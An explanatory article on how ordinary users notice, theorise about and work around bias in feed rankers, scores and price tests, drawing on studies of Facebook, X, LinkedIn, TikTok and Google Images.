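# How ordinary users discover algorithmic bias and work around recommender and scoring systems

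## What feeds, scores and prices reveal to the people they sort

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items (posts, videos, products, jobs) for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do with them. A scoring system gives a person, business or product a number or grade that other people or programs act on, such as a credit score, a driver rating or a hotel's average review score. These systems affect what people read, how much they can borrow, which jobs a delivery app offers them and sometimes what they pay for groceries.

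Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an algorithm treats groups of people that is unfair or harmful. Researchers, journalists and regulators look for it with planned tests called formal audits. Ordinary users also find it, mostly by accident. Somebody sees an odd result, compares it with a friend's, forms a theory about the cause and tests it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this process in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and argued that it catches problems companies miss, because people use systems in situations that no test team had thought of. One product team they mention spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, and learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

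Users also change what they post, click or buy based on what they believe they have found. Whether those beliefs are reliable depends on what the system computes and how little of that computation users can see.

### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds start by gathering candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the viewer follows and strangers' posts that resemble what the viewer has responded to before. LinkedIn's ranking model typically scores 512 candidates per request, as company engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. The code that X (formerly Twitter) released in September 2025 gathered about 1,700, according to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Filters remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts that are too old, which in X's code meant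 older than 48 hours.

Next a trained model estimates, for every candidate, the probability that this particular viewer will take each of several actions. Any piece of data that the system uses for this, such as watch time, a like or a job title, is a signal. In the description that accompanies its newer code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions. They include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but also blocking, muting, reporting and pressing "not interested", and one of them is merely dwelling on the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones, and adds up the products:

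score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

After a few corrections (X marks down authors who turn up repeatedly) it sorts the posts by the total.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative political post compete for the top of one viewer's feed, and the system predicts three actions.

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score with weights 1, 10, −5 | Score with weights 1, 10, −20 |
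|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Provocation | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With the first set of weights, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the provocation scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.50, so the provocation ranks first. Then an engineer changes only the weight for "not interested", from −5 to −20. The photo now scores 0.10 and the provocation 0.05, so the photo ranks first, though neither the viewer nor the people who posted have done anything different. Whoever posted the provocation sees only that it is reaching fewer people, and will probably look for the reason in the post.

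Real weights are more lopsided than these, and they change. In Twitter's 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to an early analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite. X put its working weights online on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link was worth 40 times as much as a like. Mick, an X user who reads every release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, compared with 0.708 for a like. These weights apply to predicted actions, so they affect a post's score even if nobody presses the button. At the December values, one extra percentage point of predicted "not interested" cancels almost 79 points of predicted liking.

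### Language models in the ranking

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, became part of these systems in 2025 and 2026, though they were seldom used to read posts and pick the good ones. LinkedIn tried roughly that. Its engineers described each post to an LLM in a prompt, asked whether the member would click, and used the model's score for "Yes" as the probability of a click. Hertel and colleagues report that this version never beat the existing ranker with real members. It handled numbers such as like counts badly and could not estimate how close two members were.

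LinkedIn instead adopted a transformer, the type of neural network on which LLMs run, that processes members' behaviour rather than sentences. For each member, it takes in up to 1,000 recently shown posts and what the member did with each, then predicts the response to the next. An LLM supports it by condensing each member's profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar profiles close together. Another LLM helps find candidate posts, as *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes.

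X's September 2025 code allowed Grok, the company's LLM, to attach thirteen annotations to a post, including spam and violence labels and a "slop" score. The 2026 code ranks posts with what X calls a "Grok-based transformer", trained on users' histories of likes, replies and shares. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was working on merging LLMs with the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta (2026) has since described a ranking model on the scale of an LLM, but for advertisements.

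X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking, and LinkedIn's new model uses about 80% fewer features than the old one because it picks up patterns from raw history. People trying to work out "the rules" therefore have fewer to find. Both companies still use a weighted sum at the end.

### Scores and price tests

A feed's order differs for every viewer and changes at the next refresh, while a score is a single number that stays attached to its subject. Some scores follow a fixed rule, such as the average of a driver's last hundred ratings minus a penalty for cancelled trips. Anyone who knows the rule and has the ratings can recompute the result. Other scores come from a trained model. A lender uses the records of past borrowers to fit a model that estimates the probability of missed payments from signals such as debt and payment history, then converts the estimate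 into points or a credit limit. The fitting procedure, rather than a person, determines how much an old unpaid bill counts in combination with everything else in the file, and an applicant cannot repeat that procedure. Lenders and other users of scores often apply a cut-off to make a decision, so two people one point apart can get opposite answers.

A rating looks like a simple average even when the calculation behind it is more complicated. Shen and colleagues describe how users of the travel site Booking.com began to examine its rating algorithm when hotels' scores did not match what they expected.

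Prices can change with stock, demand or the time of day. A seller may also run a price test, which means showing different customers different prices for the same item to measure how they respond. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen shoppers see a jar of coffee at $4.00 and another 1,000 see it at $4.40. If 100 of the first group and 95 of the second buy it, the higher price brings in $418 rather than $400. The grocery-delivery company Instacart is one firm whose price tests became public. In a random test, a shopper pays more than a neighbour only because they were assigned to different groups. A seller could also set each price by predicting what that customer is willing to pay, in which case the higher price would result from the shopper's own data. The shopper can't tell from the price on the screen which method the seller used.

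### The view from one account

Users see the system's output for them, such as the order of their feed, their score or their price. Most of the inputs are hidden, since few people know which of their past actions a system has kept or how it has classified them. The weights are usually hidden too. X has been the exception since August 2026, although it had withheld the weights from its January release "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported.

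Publishing the weights still leaves out the other half of the calculation, the probabilities. These come from a trained model, whose estimates for a given viewer depend on that viewer's history. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the code in Twitter's first release was not enough to explain why a certain tweet had reached a certain person. The code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach (the number of times a post appears on people's screens), because score and reach are not proportional. In the September 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer counted thirteen places where running code relied on something X had left out. For example, the code included the names of Grok's labels for "spam" and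 "low quality" but did not define the criteria for applying them.

Users also can't see other people's outputs, and this gap is the biggest obstacle to detecting bias, because bias is a difference between groups and one account shows only its own results. Suppose a ranker picks posts by one group of authors 10 times in 100, and equally good posts by a second group 9 times in 100. An author in the second group who has written 20 posts can expect 1.8 picks, compared with 2 for an author in the first. Luck alone routinely changes such a count by one or more, so the author cannot detect the difference from their own results. Telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a true difference) takes about 13,500 posts from each group.

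Formal audits work hard to get around this lack of comparison. Shen and colleagues note that Hannak and colleagues hired crowd workers to test shopping sites for price discrimination, which let them compare many shoppers' results. A single user has to improvise, like the women on LinkedIn who switched the gender on their profiles to male and watched their reach. They were trying to make the comparison from one account.

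### Proxies and feedback loops

A system can discriminate by a trait it has no record of if it uses a proxy, a signal that carries information about the trait. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people whose age, gender, race and other characteristics were known from a survey. Three LLMs repeatedly chose ten posts out of a hundred to recommend. In one version of the task, the models were given only the text of the posts, without the writers' ages. All three strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over. As a result, the oldest group was over-represented among the recommendations by 3.5 percentage points on average.

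After the researchers allowed for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical link between an author's group and selection shrank by about a third, and most of the links remained. Telling the models who the authors were added little, so deleting age or gender from the inputs would have changed little here. These were general-purpose models in an experiment, and the size of the effect on a working platform could be quite different. Platforms could also favour one group indirectly. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, LinkedIn now matches posts to members by job title, industry, seniority, location and education, among other things, and in most countries men and women are unevenly spread across jobs and industries. Only a comparison could show whether LinkedIn's system turns that unevenness into unequal reach.

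LinkedIn updates its feed-ranking models every day with members' latest responses, and a post's popularity so far is among the strongest predictors of whether the next member will linger on it, so early attention brings more showings, which bring more attention. Pagan and colleagues saw part of this effect when they gave the models likes and retweets as input. The recommended authors' average follower count rose from about 57,000 to 116,000, and the gaps between demographic groups generally widened.

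Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed the values of 715 X users and compared their algorithmic feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them. People react to what annoys them, and the system counts the reaction as interest. A user who investigates a feed therefore also changes it, because opening an offensive post to find out why it appeared, or just staring at it, can lead the system to show more like it. Viewing time counts for more than it used to. Narayanan observed in 2023 that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore it, whereas X now predicts it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk, X's owner, said in October 2026 that better predictions of viewing time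 and completed reading were on the way.

### A difference, a bias and a harm

When two people compare screens, they may find unequal results, which can have any cause. A random price test, for example, shows people different prices without treating any group worse than another. A difference is a bias only if it systematically follows group lines and is unfair or harmful. Harm means damage to somebody, such as lost income, a refused loan or an insult.

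Bias and harm occur separately more often than the public arguments suggest. Shen and colleagues point out that some harms are not biases and that some biases do no harm. A feed that shows everyone more of what enrages them may hurt its users without favouring any group. A ranker could also slightly reduce the reach of one group's posts for no good reason, which would be unfair even if nobody lost anything they would miss.

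In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, older authors had a systematic advantage over younger ones. People can accept every number in the study and still disagree about whether this is a bias. Someone who thinks a feed should put news first will call it a side effect of good ranking, while someone who thinks a 20-year-old's posts about daily life deserve the same chance will call it a bias.

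## How people first notice an algorithm at work

People can argue about whether a result is biased only after someone notices that a system chose it. The selection is easy to miss because a ranked feed looks like a list of friends' posts, and a page of image results looks like a fair sample of the world's pictures.

People often notice an algorithm when a result differs from what they expected. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia et al., 2022) describes a Twitter user who noticed an advertisement for entertainment news because they followed no celebrities. Another person noticed that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only on stories that featured a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. Other results look normal until somebody compares them, as when one spouse gets a credit limit of $5,000 and the other, with the same income, gets $20,000.

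People can also notice an algorithm when an update changes their results but their habits have stayed the same. An author who posts as usual and loses a third of their readers overnight has reason to look for a cause beyond the posts. One photo with a degrading caption is enough to start a complaint, even without earlier results or a comparison. A whole page of results can also be insulting, as when users found that a Google Images search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned overwhelmingly photos of Black women. Twitter users came to suspect that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones.

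### The posts that Facebook left out

Facebook had been choosing which friends' posts to show people for years when Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, what they knew about it. The group roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and income. The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would. These people knew they missed some posts, but thought this was because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

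The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had built to show what the filter removed. It collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends and displayed them in two columns. The left column held every post, with the hidden ones on a white background, and the right column held only the posts Facebook had shown. Another screen sorted friends by the share of their posts that Facebook had shown, from "rarely shown" (10% at most) to "mostly shown" (90% or more).

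Some participants learned that they had misjudged people they knew. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few believed that a friend had left Facebook. The woman whose remark became the paper's title had never seen anything from one acquaintance and had concluded that they weren't close. These users had noticed the silence long before the study, but they didn't suspect an algorithm because they already had an explanation that involved only people.

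Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw which posts the filter had hidden. The anger often faded as they read the posts, many of which were birthday greetings and chatter between other people. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the individual posts. Twenty-one participants came to appreciate the filter.

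Fifteen participants had known about it beforehand. Twelve of them had worked it out by comparing how often different friends turned up, like the one with about 900 friends who seemed to see only 30. Seven had reasoned that there was simply too much material for Facebook to show it all, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. (Some had learned in more than one way.)

These fifteen opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the unaware participants. All of them posted, and all had changed at least one feed setting. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, since Facebook told managers how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn about a filter by actively using the site, and that looking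 at its output is not enough. But the sample was small, and the cause could also run the other way, because someone who already suspects a filter has more reason to open the settings.

Two to six months later the researchers wrote to everyone again, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had begun to manipulate what they saw, for example by switching to the "Most Recent" view or thinking twice before liking a post. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before and six were less satisfied, including people who now worried about what they were missing. One had quit Facebook. Another felt less snubbed when a post got little response, because they had learned that many friends had probably never seen it. These results are self-reported, and the study had no control group.

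### Who knows about algorithms now

Platforms have since started to advertise the algorithms that Facebook's users once had to discover for themselves. Instagram has a control called "Your Algorithm" that lets people choose the topics they want to see, and it reached the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026). In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one, but the heaviest users preferred the algorithmic feed by 44% to 38%. This question would have made little sense to most people in the Facebook study, who thought their feeds already showed them everything.

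People can know that an algorithm exists without understanding it. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't, and only 14% said they understood it very well. IAMCR's *Managing Algorithms* cites a January 2019 Pew survey in which 74% of respondents did not know that Facebook kept a page of their advertising preferences.

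People's ratings of how well they understand algorithms are a poor guide to what they know. In *Confident kids, cautious elders*, Chung (2026) asked 1,205 US adults to rate their understanding and separately measured their knowledge of filtering, automated decisions, data use and algorithmic bias. Younger people rated themselves significantly higher, but their measured awareness was essentially the same as that of older people. The more platforms people used daily, the more their confidence exceeded their knowledge, which Chung attributes to a common tendency to mistake familiarity for understanding. A one-time survey can't establish that cause, but the results undermine the idea that young people are naturally better at detecting algorithmic bias.

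Studies disagree on whether heavy users know more about algorithms. The Facebook study found that frequent visitors were more aware, and in an older survey reported by Nieman Lab, 70.5% of Twitter users knew that algorithms choose the news stories on Facebook, compared with 54% of non-users. *When knowing more means doing less* (2025), Chung's survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, found instead that the more often people used social media, the less they knew about its algorithms. These results may be compatible. In 2015 the test was whether people knew that a filter existed, and by 2025 it had become harder. The frequent visitors who passed the 2015 test were also posting, changing settings and, in some cases, reading a page's statistics, while a young person who spends hours watching videos does none of those things.

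Education and income seem to matter more consistently than age. In *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, Cotter and Reisdorf (2020) surveyed a random sample of American internet users and found that knowledge of search algorithms was related to socioeconomic background, though they call the evidence preliminary. In *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) compared Norwegian population surveys from 2016 and 2018 and also found clear demographic differences in awareness. They sorted internet users into six types: unaware, uncertain, affirmative, neutral, sceptical and critical. Wang et al. (2024) describe an emerging "AI divide" that leaves behind people with less education and weaker privacy skills, and Eder and Sjøvaag, in *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide*, conclude that gaps between social groups seem to persist. Chung's 2025 survey found no effect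 of education or age, but its respondents' ages spanned only eight years and almost all of them had finished high school, so either effect would have been hard to detect.

In that survey, the young adults who knew most about algorithms also worried more about misinformation, but were less inclined to correct it or report it to the platform. Chung suspects they were cynical, believing that nothing one person does will make a difference, but did not measure this. If the same holds for bias, some of the people best placed to recognise it will do nothing about it.

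### Searching for bias on purpose

Someone can understand how ranking works and still never notice a system treating people unfairly. DeVos and colleagues studied how people notice such treatment by leading 23 users through three exercises between November 2020 and February 2021. They deliberately invited people from marginalised groups, and none of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative.

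The first exercise was an hour-long video interview in which participants searched Google Images and said what they were thinking. The researchers asked them to find pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. Each search was known to give lopsided results, such as mostly Black men for "thug" and mostly women nagging men for "nagging". Participants typically spotted the imbalance the researchers had in mind and often found more. Many pointed out, for instance, that the wedding pictures lacked disabled people as well as gay couples. Participants then made up their own searches.

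For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible cases they met online, each with a screenshot and a note on whom it might harm. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, between 4 and 15 each. They came across 74 of the cases in everyday use and found the other 86 by searching. The count of 74 is weak evidence of how often people discover bias unprompted, because the participants had just been trained to look for it and were paid $5 per report, up to $30. Of the 160 reports, 84 gave some sign that an algorithm was responsible and 126 explained why the result was harmful, but only 77 did both.

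DeVos and colleagues built a model with three stages. In *search inspiration*, something gives a person an idea of where to look for bias. In *sensemaking*, they decide whether the result is biased and whether it does harm. In *remediation*, they try to avoid the problem or get it fixed. People often move back and forth between the stages. For example, participants working out how a result ought to look began to doubt whether it had been biased in the first place.

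Two things influence every stage: what the person already knows and believes, including their folk theories (informal beliefs about how the system works), and what the platform makes easy to see. Google Images lays out its results in a grid, which makes both patterns and exceptions easy to spot. One participant realised that the other weddings all looked Western only after spotting one that didn't. Patterns are much harder to notice in a feed that shows one post at a time.

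Personal experience guided much of the searching, since people who have met a prejudice offline already know some places to check for it. A participant who described themselves as plus-size noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies. A computer science student guessed that a search for computer scientists would return mostly men. Some experience was second-hand. One person with a Black partner was angered by the "thug" results, and another looked up "maid" because of the film *The Help*, in which Black women play the maids.

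Experience also misled people. Some searched for a term because they expected bias, then claimed to have found it on little or no evidence. After seeing one or two pictures of a minority group, some participants concluded that the group was underrepresented and others that it was represented well enough. In the results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought that every race appeared and another saw no variety in skin tone, but they searched separately and may have seen different pictures.

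Many participants judged search results against their idea of reality. One argued that if all firefighters were white men, a search for firefighters should show white men. This test works only if the person's idea of reality comes from something other than the search results. Seven of the 23 participants used the results to learn what the world was like, including one who saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that women dominated the field. People who use results this way can miss bias because they have no separate source to check the results against.

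When participants disliked what they found, most of their remedies were modest. Twelve took some step of their own, such as typing "Indian wedding" instead of "wedding". One, in a lesbian partnership and tired of pictures of straight weddings, typed "lesbian wedding" from the start. These narrower searches return better pictures, but the person no longer sees what everyone else gets by default. Others wanted to complain but didn't know whom to contact.

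### What groups caught

In the third exercise, groups of three to five participants met in four workshops to examine anonymous reports from the diaries. Each group picked a case and wrote a joint report on it.

The groups were better than most of the original reporters at thinking of other explanations. In one diary report, a user objected that a search for "pretty ear piercings" had returned only white women. A workshop member wondered whether the pictures had come from a jewellery company's advertisement, in which case the company's choice of models might explain the result. Another group discussed a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos about game design by and for men. The group listed what it would need to know before blaming the algorithm: the viewer's age and gender, their past searches, and whether they had personalised advertising switched on or were browsing in private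 mode.

In discussion, members also brought up people whom the reports had overlooked. A search for "person with disability" had returned mainly wheelchairs and canes. One member recalled getting misleading search results when their family looked for information about a child's autism. Another linked the invisibility of some disabilities to doctors who don't believe women and minorities about their pain. In a conversation about pictures of romantic couples, a 46-year-old spoke up for elderly couples.

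The groups may have raised good doubts partly because the researchers gave each of them a form that asked what evidence was missing. The YouTube group hardly considered the question until it reached that part of the form. The groups usually could not settle their doubts because they could not question the person who had filed the report. Even so, it is easy to check at the time whether a picture is an advertisement, and doing so can prevent a false accusation later.

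### Who sees harm in the same picture

Twenty-three people are too few to show which users react most strongly to bias. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,179 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw three image searches that earlier work had identified as biased, plus a harmless one for "flower" or "tree", and rated the harm of each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share of each group who rated a search somewhat, very or totally harmful.

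| Participants | Professors or doctors, only men | Couples or weddings, only heterosexual | Babies or chief executives, only white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other genders | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other orientations | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other races | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

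With the other factors held constant, belonging to a marginalised gender multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by 1.56 to 1.89, depending on the search, and having a marginalised sexual orientation multiplied them by 1.25 to 1.84. But participants from marginalised races gave no higher ratings than others, even to the all-white results, and gave slightly lower ones to the heterosexual couples. Kingsley and colleagues don't know why race did not have the same effect. They suggest that publicity about racism may have made people of every race alert to it, and they found that some participants excused the absence of same-sex couples because the couples shown were racially mixed.

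People who had often faced discrimination in their daily lives saw more harm, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no difference. A company trying to find out how its system might hurt people would therefore gain little by asking only its most technical users.

The researchers also report that awareness of social bias leads people to give harsher ratings, but their figures seem to contradict this. In all three sets of searches, people who called themselves "not very aware" gave harsher ratings than those who called themselves "very aware". Either the labels are in the wrong order or self-reported awareness is again a poor measure of actual awareness.

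The written explanations show why people disagreed about the same page of results. The researchers read 324 of them, 108 each from people who saw harm, people who saw none and people who were undecided. Of those who saw harm, 46 objected that the results erased people who exist, such as Black and female chief executives, and 18 feared practical consequences, such as girls giving up on becoming doctors. Of those who saw none, 47 treated the search as purely technical and considered results good if they fitted the query. Another 31 thought the pictures were diverse enough, and 10 said they reflected society as it is.

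A high rating doesn't show that a user at home would notice the bias, because the participants were shown the searches and asked to judge their bias. A higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate either, since there is no agreed measure of how harmful a page of search results showing white babies is.

### Harms that stay out of sight

Image search is one of the easiest places to notice bias because anyone can run a search and see the faces side by side. *Understanding how users may work around algorithmic bias* (Overbye-Thompson and Rice, 2025) sorts situations by whether a bias exists and whether the user perceives it. A bias that nobody perceives produces no complaints or diary entries, so we can't use the famous discoveries to estimate how much unperceived bias exists.

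Users are likely to miss small differences, because one account produces too few results to reveal them. They can also miss large losses that build up slowly. If a ranker cuts someone's reach by 1% a week, ordinary ups and downs hide each cut, but after a year the person has lost 41% of their audience. Since no single week stood out, they will probably decide that people have grown tired of them.

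People can also miss a bias because it matches what they expect. If users look for an explanation only when a result clashes with their expectations, then someone who assumes that engineers are men has no reason to question a page of male engineers. The most widely shared stereotypes are therefore the least likely to surprise anyone.

Something that never appears is the hardest thing to notice. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 40% of the men and 30% of the equally qualified women who are looking for such work. A woman who isn't shown the advertisement sees others in its place and doesn't know that the job exists, whereas the Facebook users could at least wonder why a friend had gone quiet.

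Comparing screens with a male friend would be an unreliable test. If each person's chance of seeing the advertisement is independent of the other's, only the man would see it in about 28 of 100 such pairs, and only the woman in about 18. In nearly four in ten of the pairs that found a difference, it would be the opposite of the overall pattern.

Some people can't compare anything because they never use the system that scores them. DeVos and colleagues note that when a child welfare agency or a court relies on a risk score, public employees use the system, but the resulting decisions affect families or defendants. Gig workers use the app that manages them, but often can't tell how it works. Some discovered that their pay was unequal only when other apps let them compare their wages.

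## How people form theories of an algorithm, and how often they are right

Once people notice that an algorithm chose what they see, they usually try to explain its choices. Cognitive scientists call such explanations folk theories. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) defines them as intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain what a technological system does. People had folk theories about thermostats long before social media feeds existed, as Quartz noted in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works*. Some people think a thermostat switches the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, then switches it off. Others think the dial works like a valve, so they turn it far up to warm a cold room faster. An ordinary thermostat doesn't heat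 the room any faster this way, but the room does get warm, so the theory seems to work.

Someone with a mental model of an algorithm can work out what the system would do if they changed something. A folk theory may be vaguer and cover much more, including the company's motives. The belief that Instagram pushes celebrities because they bring in money is a folk theory, but people can't use it to predict which of two celebrities' posts will come first. Researchers who collect folk theories mostly want to know how users think. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that these researchers seldom check whether the theories are correct.

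### Where the theories come from

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, at or near an American university, about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. When a participant mentioned a factor, the interviewers wrote it on a card. They then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decided who would see their posts. About nine in ten drew on their own experience of the platform. Half combined this with outside information, mostly from friends, partners and the press.

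Some of the reasoning was good. An exchange student from Singapore noticed that Instagram did not rank friends in the United States above friends back home, and concluded that location didn't count for much. Other inferences were shakier. One participant saw a button for hiding certain kinds of posts and decided that content must be a key factor in the ranking. Another had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when her boyfriend told her he had read the same thing on Reddit. Neither she nor her boyfriend had seen Facebook's system, and the people on Reddit may have been guessing from their own feeds, as she had.

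People also draw on company statements. One participant had learned partly from Facebook's help pages. Users and creators also share tips about ranking, a practice researchers call algorithmic gossip. These sources can produce very different accounts of the same system. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) collected ten folk theories of Facebook's feed from 40 users.

DeVito and colleagues judged that 17 of their 28 participants would change their theories when they learned something new. Some of this flexibility may have been politeness, because the interviewer handed participants extra cards with factors they hadn't mentioned and asked them to adjust their answers. Eight participants held firm and ignored the new cards or put them near the bottom. One of them rejected every card and insisted on trusting their own observations. These eight had relied mostly on what they had seen on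 the platform and had rarely checked it against what others had seen.

Theories also differ in how detailed they are. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks and sorted their thinking into four levels. At the level of *basic awareness*, people know that an algorithm does something but can't say what. One participant called it "internet magic". People who think in terms of *causal powers* believe it has a particular effect, such as choosing which posts their friends see, but don't know how it does this. Those with *mechanistic fragments* have a list of factors, which they shuffle and reweigh as they go along. At the level of *mechanistic ordering*, people also claim to know how the factors fit together. One person drew a flow chart in which a post that collected likes quickly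 went to the top of the feed and any other post went to a niche audience.

These levels describe how complex a theory is, and a more complex theory can be less accurate. The flow chart looks more expert than the simple belief that the feed predicts what people will react to, but the simple belief is closer to how X and LinkedIn rank posts.

### Theories about who gets filtered out

Many folk theories concern what the system has inferred about the user. For *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) searched Twitter for nine months for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm and questioned 25 of the people who wrote them. One, a 23-year-old student, had posted about being broke and single and shopped for a baby-shower present. Facebook then suggested dating and pregnancy apps side by side. A Democrat in New York, whose feed was full of conservative politics and celebrity gossip, decided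 the algorithm had misjudged her, though she also blamed herself for adding so many friends while at school in rural Texas.

Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" covers how people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and what those ideas lead them to do. Bucher treats these ideas as more than mistakes because they can change the system. If enough users believe that a comment helps a friend's post more than a like does, they will comment more, and a model that learns from behaviour will learn from those comments. Bucher's 25 participants had all publicly complained about the algorithm or marvelled at it, so the study can't show how common such ideas are.

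Some people believe that the algorithm knows them better than they know themselves. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* describes posts and essays that credit TikTok's feed with revealing to people that they were gay. Others believe that the algorithm holds them back because of who they are. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users who thought that it suppressed content connected with marginalised groups. These users named race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and political and social justice groups. The researchers call this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, and they call the advantage of people whom the algorithm favours "algorithmic privilege". In response, participants changed how they presented themselves, and some acted together to resist the suppression.

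Later research has found similar beliefs elsewhere. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) builds on the strainer theory through interviews with ten Black femme creators. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2025) surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that marginalised users often felt censored for posts that broke no rules.

These studies record what people believe and experience. They don't measure whether TikTok shows marginalised people's posts to fewer viewers. Under the strainer theory, TikTok also actively suppresses these posts because of the poster's identity. A person could be right about losing viewers but wrong about the reason. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, for example, younger authors were at a disadvantage even though there was no rule against the young.

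### Predicting the choices of 25 feeds

Popowski and colleagues tested how accurate people's theories are. They built 25 ranking algorithms and randomly assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one, about 50 per algorithm. Without being told the ranking rule, participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter, with posts that the algorithm ranked highly at the top and posts that it ranked very low at the bottom. Each post showed its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

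Participants then practised on pairs of posts they hadn't seen before. They predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher and learned after each pair whether they were right. In the final test, they judged new pairs without feedback. They earned ten cents for each correct answer above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions. It had to be *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind. It had to be *compact*, so that people can hold it as a single idea. (Likes, replies and retweets can count as one idea, "engagement".) And it had to be *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm applies the idea much as the person would. These are some of the rules they used:

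| Posts rank higher if they have | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More severe toxicity, as scored by a deep-learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better writing, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better or worse writing, depending on whether they have many likes | Yes | No | Yes |
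| More likes, after the researchers add random noise to the counts | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. They predicted even the least predictable of the five algorithms that met all three conditions correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the other twenty. Meeting only one or two of the conditions did not measurably improve accuracy.

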